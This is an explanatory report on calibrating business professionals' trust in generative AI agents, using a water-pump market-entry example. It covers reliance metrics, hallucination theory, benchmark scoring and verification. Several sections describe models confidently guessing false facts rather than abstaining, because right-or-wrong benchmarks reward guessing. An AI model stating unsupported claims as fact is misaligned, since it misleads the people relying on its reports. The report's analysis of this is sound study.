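# Trust calibration between business professionals and generative AI agents that produce unverified claims

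## What does it mean for trust in an AI agent to be well calibrated?

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to the system's actual reliability. The idea comes from research on automation such as autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, where an operator must decide when to let a machine work and when to step in. Business professionals now make that decision about generative AI, often many times in a single document.

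A generative AI model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and other data, and that produces new text, code or images on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. An agent is a generative model that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search, files and code. An agent writing a report may look up sources, open spreadsheets, run calculations and produce forty pages before anyone reads a line. Those pages consist largely of unverified claims, which are statements that may be true but that nobody has yet checked against evidence. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people use AI systems that organisations offer to customers,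 patients and staff. They point out that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent, so a reader has little on the page to tell them apart.

Suppose a consulting team asks an AI agent to draft a market-entry report for a water pump manufacturer considering a country where it has never traded. The draft contains 200 checkable claims about the size of the market, the import duty on pumps, the competitors and their shares, and the licences an importer needs. Of these claims, 190 are right and 10 are wrong. Nobody on the team knows those totals, and the draft doesn't indicate which claims are wrong.

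### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

An agent's trustworthiness on a given kind of task is how often its output is good enough for the purpose. Across all the claims in the pump report, it is 95%. Trust is a person's expectation that the output will be good enough. Reliance is what the person then does with the output, which may be accepting, editing, checking or rejecting it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give the standard account of how trust differs from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when they face uncertainty and have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences indirectly. Beliefs about the machine inform the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Lee and See warn that defining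 trust as the behaviour itself confuses its effects with those of workload or of operators' confidence in their own skill.

A person can trust an agent without relying on it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A partner in the consulting firm might trust the agent's market sizing and still have an analyst redo it because the client's contract requires it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already identified trust, mental workload and risk as influences on whether operators use automation. They concluded that interactions among these influences, together with large differences between individuals, make use hard to predict.

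Relying on generative AI without trusting it seems to be common. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, yet 66% of employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% reported making mistakes in their work because of AI. The trust figure covers all respondents and the other two cover employees, so these figures don't show how many people rely on AI despite distrusting it.

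The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports a 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, in which 84% used AI tools or planned to and 46% did not trust the tools' accuracy. If both percentages refer to the same respondents, at least 30% distrusted the tools but used them or planned to. Using a tool doesn't mean accepting its output unchecked, and a distrustful developer who tests every line is behaving sensibly. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes adoption and distrust as rising together.

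People sometimes rely on a source they doubt. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who compared explanations written by people with explanations written by AI. The students used AI heavily despite doubting it, because it was private and always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one of them said. They avoided their teaching assistants, whom they trusted, for fear of looking incompetent. Professionals with a deadline and a busy senior colleague could well behave the same way, though a study of eight students cannot establish that they do. If they do, changing how much a firm's staff trust an agent may not change how they use its output.

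Blanchard and colleagues further distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision. Suppose an associate on the pump project doubts the import duty, looks it up in an out-of-date database that has the same wrong figure, and leaves it in. The associate was sceptical and attempted verification, but still relied on a false claim. A colleague who strikes out a competitor's market share because it "looks off" has rejected a claim without verifying it.

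Nearly all of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate record reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When participants keep accepting false answers, experimenters therefore often cannot tell whether the participants suspected nothing, suspected something but did not check, or checked and missed the error. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

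### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

A reviewer relies on an agent appropriately by accepting its correct claims and rejecting its incorrect ones. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or redoing output that is right. Parasuraman and Riley earlier used "misuse" and "disuse" for much the same failings, and Lee and See give examples of both from industry. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

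Suppose a reviewer called Ana goes through the pump report. She accepts 180 claims and rejects 20.

| | Ana accepts | Ana rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is right | 178 (appropriate) | 12 (underreliance) | 190 |
| Claim is wrong | 2 (overreliance) | 8 (appropriate) | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Each failing has a rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

- Overreliance rate = wrong claims accepted ÷ all wrong claims = 2 ÷ 10 = 20%.
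- Underreliance rate = right claims rejected ÷ all right claims = 12 ÷ 190 = 6.3%.

Ana's detection rate is the share of the agent's errors that she finds. It is the complement of her overreliance rate, 80%. That figure is invented for the arithmetic, and only measurement can show the rates of real professionals.

Her colleague Ben also accepts 180 claims and rejects 20, but 19 of the 20 he rejects are right. Their manager, Carla, is in a hurry and accepts everything.

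| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Overreliance rate | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Underreliance rate | 6.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong claims left among those accepted | 2 of 180 | 9 of 180 | 10 of 200 |
| Share of accept-or-reject decisions that are correct | 93% | 86% | 95% |

Ben rejects a tenth of the right claims and a tenth of the wrong ones, so he would have done as well by drawing lots. One accepted claim in twenty is still wrong, the same proportion as in the agent's draft. Yet anyone who looked only at acceptance rates would take him for Ana's equal. The algebra shows why. If *e* is the share of claims that are wrong, *O* the overreliance rate and *U* the underreliance rate, then

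acceptance rate = *e* × *O* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *U*).

That is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of *O* and *U* give the same result. Because *e* is only 0.05 here, the acceptance rate would rise by just five percentage points if a reviewer went from catching every error to catching none.

The bottom row of the table shows that Carla, who checked nothing, has the highest share of correct decisions, because wrong claims are rare and she accepts all the correct ones. An organisation that scored its reviewers this way would reward them for not checking. The score treats a needless rejection and a missed error as equally bad, which few clients would.

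Researchers have the same problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was the accuracy of the final decision. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis object that agreement and switching don't show whether the reliance was appropriate, since neither accounts for whether the advice was correct. The same objection applies to *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026), which cites a survey of 410 developers as a sign that developers actively calibrate their trust, because even daily users accepted few of the AI's initial suggestions. They may be calibrating their trust, but the acceptance rate would also be low if they were rejecting suggestions as Ben does.

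Published rates are also hard to compare because their denominators differ. Ana's two missed errors are 20% of the wrong claims, 1.1% of the claims she accepted and 1% of all claims. Some of the formulas that Raees and Papangelis collect from studies divide by the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered questions with the help of two AI systems, reports that AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. That 1.7% is not comparable with Ana's 20%. Both of the experiment's rates are averages, and they were much higher in some situations. Overreliance rose above 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer, and underreliance on correct advice reached 64.5% when one system confirmed a team's own wrong answer.

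Most of these experiments also record what the person thought before seeing the advice, which the two-by-two table leaves out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possibilities when the two differ. A person who was right can keep their answer or accept the wrong advice, and a person who was wrong can accept the right advice or keep their answer. Counting these cases separates judgement from coincidence, since someone who accepts a correct answer may already have held that view. The method suits an agent's report less well. The consulting team had no import duty in mind until the agent supplied one, so there is no first answer to compare.

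Any accept-or-reject measure is hard to apply to a report, because generated text can be partly right and people edit it. Raees and Papangelis note that the existing measures come mostly from classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and 20 of their 22 studies used novices. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes research that treats reliance as accepting or rejecting all or part of an output. Working claim by claim follows that approach, with an edit counting as a rejection of the part that changed. The table's 200 claims still don't cover anything the agent left out, such as the largest local pump maker if the draft never mentions it.

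### Calibrated trust and calibrated models

The team's trust in the pump report is calibrated if the team expects about one claim in twenty to be wrong. A team that expected no errors would overtrust the agent, and a team that expected sixty would, in Lee and See's vocabulary, distrust it. Two well-known tendencies lead people to trust too much or too little. Automation bias is the habit of favouring an automated system's suggestions and discounting contrary information from other sources, even when that information is correct. Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to take advice from an algorithm that one would take from a person.

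*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, treats trust as calibrated when a person's judgements and behaviour track what the system can do under the conditions that person meets. A high level of trust is therefore not a fault in itself. A questionnaire, however careful, measures only the person's trust, so it cannot show on its own whether that trust matches the system's capability. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine's capability, and they call for more research.

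Lee and See add two requirements beyond matching the average: resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose six of the ten wrong claims in the pump report fall among 20 claims about licences and duties. The agent is then right 70% of the time on those and about 98% of the time on the other 180. A team that expects 95% throughout is right about the average but trusts the first group too much and the second slightly too little. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A team whose trust is specific has separate expectations for the agent's arithmetic and its reading of foreign regulations, and revises both when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

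According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), research on automation counts trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A partner who expects 95% accuracy because the prose is polished happens to be right about this draft, but would expect the same of a less accurate agent that wrote as well. Researchers usually test for this causal link by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring whether people's reliance changes with it. The test is reasonable, but it infers trust from reliance, and some people, such as the students in Pal and colleagues' study, rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust.

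A team can have perfectly calibrated trust and still not know which claims are wrong. If it knows only that 95% of the claims are right, then each claim is probably right, and a team that accepts every claim for that reason passes all ten errors to the client. Its trust is calibrated, but its overreliance rate is 100%. To do better, it has to verify some of the claims or learn where errors tend to cluster. How far it should go depends on how much harm a missed error would do, which is why *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* ties trust to the consequences of failure as well as to the person relying on the agent and the conditions of use.

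In AI research, "calibration" can also mean model calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which it gives 80% confidence are true. This measure doesn't depend on how much users trust the model. Users who never see a well-calibrated model's confidence figures may have little idea how far to trust it, while a team with a long, checked record of a badly calibrated model's output may know quite precisely. Blanchard and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Steyvers and colleagues that found a systematic gap between what language models can answer correctly and what users believe they can. The gap narrowed when the models' explanations reflected their actual confidence.

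According to *AI, Take the Wheel*, eliminating both reliance errors requires both well-calibrated systems and discerning users. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. An agent that attached 95% confidence to each of the 200 claims would be perfectly calibrated, since 190 of them are true, but this wouldn't help Ana find the other ten. She needs confidence figures that are lower for the wrong claims than for the right ones. Whether any method of measuring a model's confidence provides them is an empirical question.

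## Why do generative models state things that may be false?

The ten wrong claims in the pump report came from the same process as the 190 right ones. A language model, the kind of generative model that produces text, builds an answer by choosing likely words one after another, and likely words can form a false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically which false statements to expect and why later training hasn't removed them. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for the journal *Nature* and adds an experiment.

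Generative models are trained in two stages, and both help explain why they state things that may be false. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model to make its answers more useful and accurate. According to Kalai and colleagues, pretraining makes some errors unavoidable in a base model, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing.

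"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example from DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time. The model was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's date of birth and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From writing text to judging it

A base model's training text contains some false statements, but Kalai and colleagues prove that the model would make false statements even if every sentence in that text were true. The proof allows for models that never err, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that only repeats sentences from an error-free collection. But both predict text poorly, and pretraining optimises prediction.

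The proof links writing to a simpler task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors, with "I don't know" counting as valid. Write |*V*| and |*E*| for the sizes of the two sets. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Make a test pile. Half of it consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text. The other half consists of errors, all equally common.
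2. Use the model as a judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, count that as a verdict of "valid". Otherwise count it as a verdict of "error".
3. Find the misjudgement rate, which is the share of the pile that the judge gets wrong.
4. Compare this with the generation error rate, which is the share of false statements in the text that the model itself writes.

The result is a lower bound:

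generation error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The factor of two comes from comparing the pile with the model's output. Each false statement that the judge passes as valid makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the pile, because the errors share half the pile equally. The model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that share. The judge's other mistakes are true statements that fall at or below the line. These make up some proportion of the training text, and if the model predicts well, statements at or below the line make up about the same proportion of its output. Little of that output can be true, because there are only |*V*| true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be false.

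The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration. It is the difference between the share of training text above the line and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small because, whenever the two shares differ, raising or lowering the probability of everything above the line would improve the model's predictions.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of the pile, at least 19.5% minus *δ* of what it writes about birthdays is false.

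The bound relates errors in generated text to errors in classification, whose causes are well understood. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, so models rarely misspell. Other errors arise because the model is a poor fit for the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D. Birthdays are harder because no pattern connects a person's name with their date of birth.

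### Facts that appear only once

The training text provides an estimate of how often a base model will be wrong about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first derived this estimate from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next item will be new is the share of the sample made up of items seen once. If 200 of 1,000 sampled facts appear once, the chance that the next fact is new is about 20%.

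A base model that predicts well will therefore devote about 20% of its output on the subject to facts it has never seen. It has no way of telling which unseen statements are true, and nearly all the candidates are false. So about 20% of its output will be false as well. Kalai and colleagues extend this to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". Let *s* be the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and let |*E*| now be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

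error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

With 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of them seen only once, the floor on the error rate is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, less *δ*. Kalai and colleagues also describe a way to train a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above *s*, so the floor is close to the best such a model can do. The floor is useful only for questions with many possible wrong answers, such as those about dates, names and amounts. For a yes-or-no question, 2/|*E*| is 2, which makes the floor negative and therefore uninformative.

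By this argument, the agent in the pump example should do well on facts that thousands of pages mention, such as the country's capital and its largest trading partner. It should do much worse on a licence fee that appears in a single official notice.

The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. Invented books and articles were among the most notorious early examples, but real publications tend to appear many times, in reference lists, on authors' web pages and in indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent publications. The later paper suggests that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

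Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between rare facts and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used bigram models, which are language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, so a 50% rate of false statements when every fact appears once doesn't contradict it.

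Miao and Kearns then trained four small transformer models, which have the same basic design as current language models, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. The theory also predicts that a model can hallucinate less by becoming worse calibrated, so they deliberately made one model overconfident by repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. In two models of another design, the same step increased hallucination, but repeating examples at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%.

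These experiments support the predicted relationship under controlled conditions. They don't measure how strong it is in commercial models, which are far larger and have been through extensive post-training. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the experiments tested, are listed as the paper's reviewers.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q*, so guessing never scores worse on average than admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this scoring.

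A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and answering pays only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right:

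| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this case as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct penalty, 3.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks include the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student does in an exam. For the *Nature* paper, they tried this on four leading models of 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. In a first run that mentioned no scoring rule, the safeguard cut the wrong answers of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about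 44% of the questions to about 14%, but it also cut the right answers from 49% to 42%. The safer version would therefore rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When they included the scoring rule in the questions, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero.

In the same experiment, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard when the stated penalties for errors were 3 and 9 points. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so telling them about the penalties didn't make them cautious enough.

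The arithmetic in the scoring argument is sound, and the experiment shows that an accuracy leaderboard can penalise a safer model. But neither establishes how much of the hallucination in current models results from such leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues also concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use, because users seldom tell a model how confident it should be before it answers. For example, a consultant who asks for a competitor's market share rarely adds that a wrong figure would do three times as much harm as a right one would do good.

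### Models that abstain

Kalai and Vempala reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, although the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, suggests it. Their bound applies to base models that predict text well, and a model can avoid it by giving up some calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial example, a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict text very poorly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain when uncertain.

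Models differ greatly in how readily they abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on the names of 200 microbes that don't exist. The instructions allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species, but the worst model still classified 92% of the invented microbes, while the best, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, classified 0.5%. Abstaining was always correct in this test, so excessive caution couldn't lower a model's score.

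### Private facts and retrieval

A consulting report depends on many facts that no public text contains, such as the pump manufacturer's unit costs or the discount it has promised a distributor. In the theorem, once-seen facts matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen. A client's private facts are all unseen, and a larger collection of public text wouldn't change this. Kalai and colleagues also assume that users' questions resemble those in the training data, and they expect higher error rates when the questions differ, as questions about one firm's internal affairs do.

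Many published accounts give manufacturers' profit margins, so a model can still easily produce a plausible margin for this manufacturer. It can avoid guessing only by answering "I don't know" or by getting the figure from the client's documents.

The second course is retrieval. The system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt before it answers. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, and the theory suggests why. If the client's price list is in the prompt, for example, the model can read a price instead of having to recall or invent one. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document in its prompt, because a system can compare each statement with the document and remove those that don't match. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in such contradictions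 than in errors of general knowledge when it developed GPT-4.

Models still make such errors. Kalai and Vempala cite research in which models summarising or translating a text added facts that weren't in it, even when instructed to use only that text. Retrieval also doesn't prevent arithmetic errors. An agent can take the right unit cost and duty from the client's files and still multiply them wrongly.

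Other failures start with the search. If it finds nothing, the model still lacks the answer, and under right-or-wrong grading a guess scores at least as well as admitting that. The agent may also search for the wrong thing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark announcement from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a question about "MCP". In context this clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, but a model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence". A search can also return an out-of-date price list, and the agent's figure will then be wrong even though it matches its source.

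Kalai and colleagues leave another kind of error out of their theory. For example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake, and retrieving more documents about mobile phones wouldn't correct it. The report has the same fault if the agent retrieves accurate figures for all pumps but the pump manufacturer sells only irrigation pumps.

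### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience measures how often models guess when they don't know. At its launch in November 2025 it had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields that included business, law and health. It tests recall, and it reports a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. The rate is not the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines it as

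hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that two 2025 models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both answered 39% of the questions correctly but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Each model failed to give a correct answer to 61 of every 100 questions. Grok 4 answered about 39 of those wrongly and GPT-5 about 49. Roughly half of the answers Grok 4 gave were therefore wrong, although its hallucination rate was 64%.

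The rates of leading models in late 2026 range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, its Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The rate also depends on the effort setting. Carbon's 11% is for high effort, at which the model reasons more before answering, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% on medium effort.

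A model can have a high hallucination rate and still do very well overall. Claude Fable 5.2, also from Anthropic, leads the current benchmark with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. The model rarely lacks the answer, but when it does, it guesses more often than it declines to answer.

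A low rate can likewise come from a model that knows little. A model that declined every question would score 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%.

Suppose the consulting team puts 100 questions of this difficulty to Claude Fable 5.2 and to a cautious model that knows 60 of the answers and has a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 would return about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and the team would have to find the wrong ones itself because nothing would mark them. The cautious model would return 60 right answers and one or two wrong ones, and would leave most of the other 38 questions visibly unanswered for the team to work on.

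Comparisons over time need the same care. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so rates from before and after are not directly comparable. Developers' own figures can be even harder to compare with these. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. It changed GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. Both organisations found that the newer model hallucinated less, but their rates of 51% and 2% for it clearly don't measure the same thing.

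These percentages don't estimate the share of false claims in a business report, because the questions in AA-Omniscience are deliberately hard and an agent with search and a client's files can look up much of the information it lacks. Artificial Analysis separately tests how well agents work from documents. In its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, an agent gets no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

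A model's answers to the same question can also vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so a model can be right once and wrong the next time. If a model has an independent 97% chance of being right each time it answers a certain question, it will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. An agent that gave the correct import duty when the team tested it may therefore give a wrong one when a colleague asks again.

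## Why must someone who knows the situation check an agent's work?

A reviewer who knows nothing about pumps can confirm in a minute that the customs table behind a figure in the pump report exists, but only someone who knows what the company will ship, from where and when, can decide whether the duty in that table applies to this manufacturer. The sentence in the draft looks the same whether or not the duty applies, so the team has to work out what kind of check each claim needs.

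Five questions sort the claims in a business document by what it takes to check them:

| Question | A possible error in the pump report | Who or what can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The draft cites a government irrigation survey that nobody ever carried out | A non-expert or a program |
| Does the source support the statement? | The draft says pump imports grew 12% a year, but the cited table covers all farm machinery | A careful non-expert, and a program for some claims |
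| Does the statement fit this client, place and date? | The draft gives the 5% duty on complete pumps, but the company plans to ship parts and assemble them locally | People who know the client's plans and the country's customs rules |
| Is the method valid? | The market estimate adds importers' sales to retailers' sales and so counts many pumps twice | Someone who knows how to size this kind of market |
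| Is something important missing? | The draft never mentions the largest local pump maker | Someone who knows the market |

The tariff schedule does give 5% for complete pumps, so an assistant who looked up the duty would confirm it. The figure is wrong only because this company plans to ship parts. Finding the error takes a situational check, which means confirming that a claim holds for this client, place, date and purpose, not only in general.

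### Checking a statement against its source

Anyone with a search engine can look for a cited document, and a program can look for hundreds at once. Deloitte, a consulting firm, could have used such a search to catch citations of non-existent publications in reports it wrote for governments in Australia and Canada. Instead, outsiders found the false citations after the firm delivered the reports. The check works less well on obscure sources. A small ministry may publish a survey only on paper or only in the local language, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the agent invented the survey.

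It is harder to establish that a source supports a statement, because a number can appear in the source but refer to something else. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 scientific papers each, following up on existing research, and released the files the agents produced in the process. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, searched those files for the origin of 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. The equivalent error in the pump report would be to present the profit margin the agent calculated for its low-price scenario as the expected margin.

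A program that checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would have accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the wording around a number with the results it might have come from, and tests the match against decoy numbers of similar size. Of the 85 numbers this program certified, human reviewers could trace 78 to the correct result.

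But the program certified only 23% of the claims. Human reviewers could trace most of the rest, 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so if a firm rejected every uncertified claim as false, most of its rejections would be wrong. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the sound numbers, but also about three times as many misplaced ones. On this evidence, a program can clear part of a document and leave the rest to people. It establishes only that the numbers it clears came from the right calculation, not that the calculation makes sense.

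### Checks that need knowledge of the case

A flawed method can produce a wrong answer from correct inputs. Suppose importers sold 40,000 pumps last year and retailers sold 38,000, and both figures match their sources. The agent adds them and reports a market of 78,000, although the retailers bought most of their pumps from the importers. A program can confirm the addition, but a reviewer needs to know how pumps reach farmers to notice that many were counted twice.

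Checking a draft line by line can't reveal a missing competitor, so it helps to list what the draft should contain before reading it. A program can then compare the draft with the list, but someone who knows the market has to write the list.

The facts needed for a situational check may be spread across several people. The manufacturer's engineer knows that the pumps come with a solar controller, a customs broker knows whether the controller changes their tariff category, and the sales director knows that one distributor was promised exclusivity. The most senior consultant on the project may know none of this, so seniority is a poor guide to who should check a claim.

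The team can narrow the gap by giving the agent the client's files. If the shipping plan is among them, the agent can apply the duty on parts, and a non-expert can compare its figure with the two documents. But someone still has to realise that the shipping plan matters, and some relevant information was only mentioned in a meeting.

People who use generative AI at work seem to make a similar distinction between what they know and what the model supplies. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 knowledge workers for *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*. The workers generally trusted a model's output when they had supplied and vetted the content themselves, for example when they asked it to improve the wording of a text. They distrusted facts that the model introduced and felt they had to verify them. This is reasonable, since people who wrote the original text are well placed to see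 whether the new version means the same. They still need to check it, because models sometimes add facts when they rewrite a text.

### How errors build up over a long task

Agents now attempt work that would take a professional several days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress with the "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

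METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR pays people to do the tasks, runs each agent on each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

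The 27-hour horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the speed of progress hardly changed under different assumptions. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. With an error that large, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

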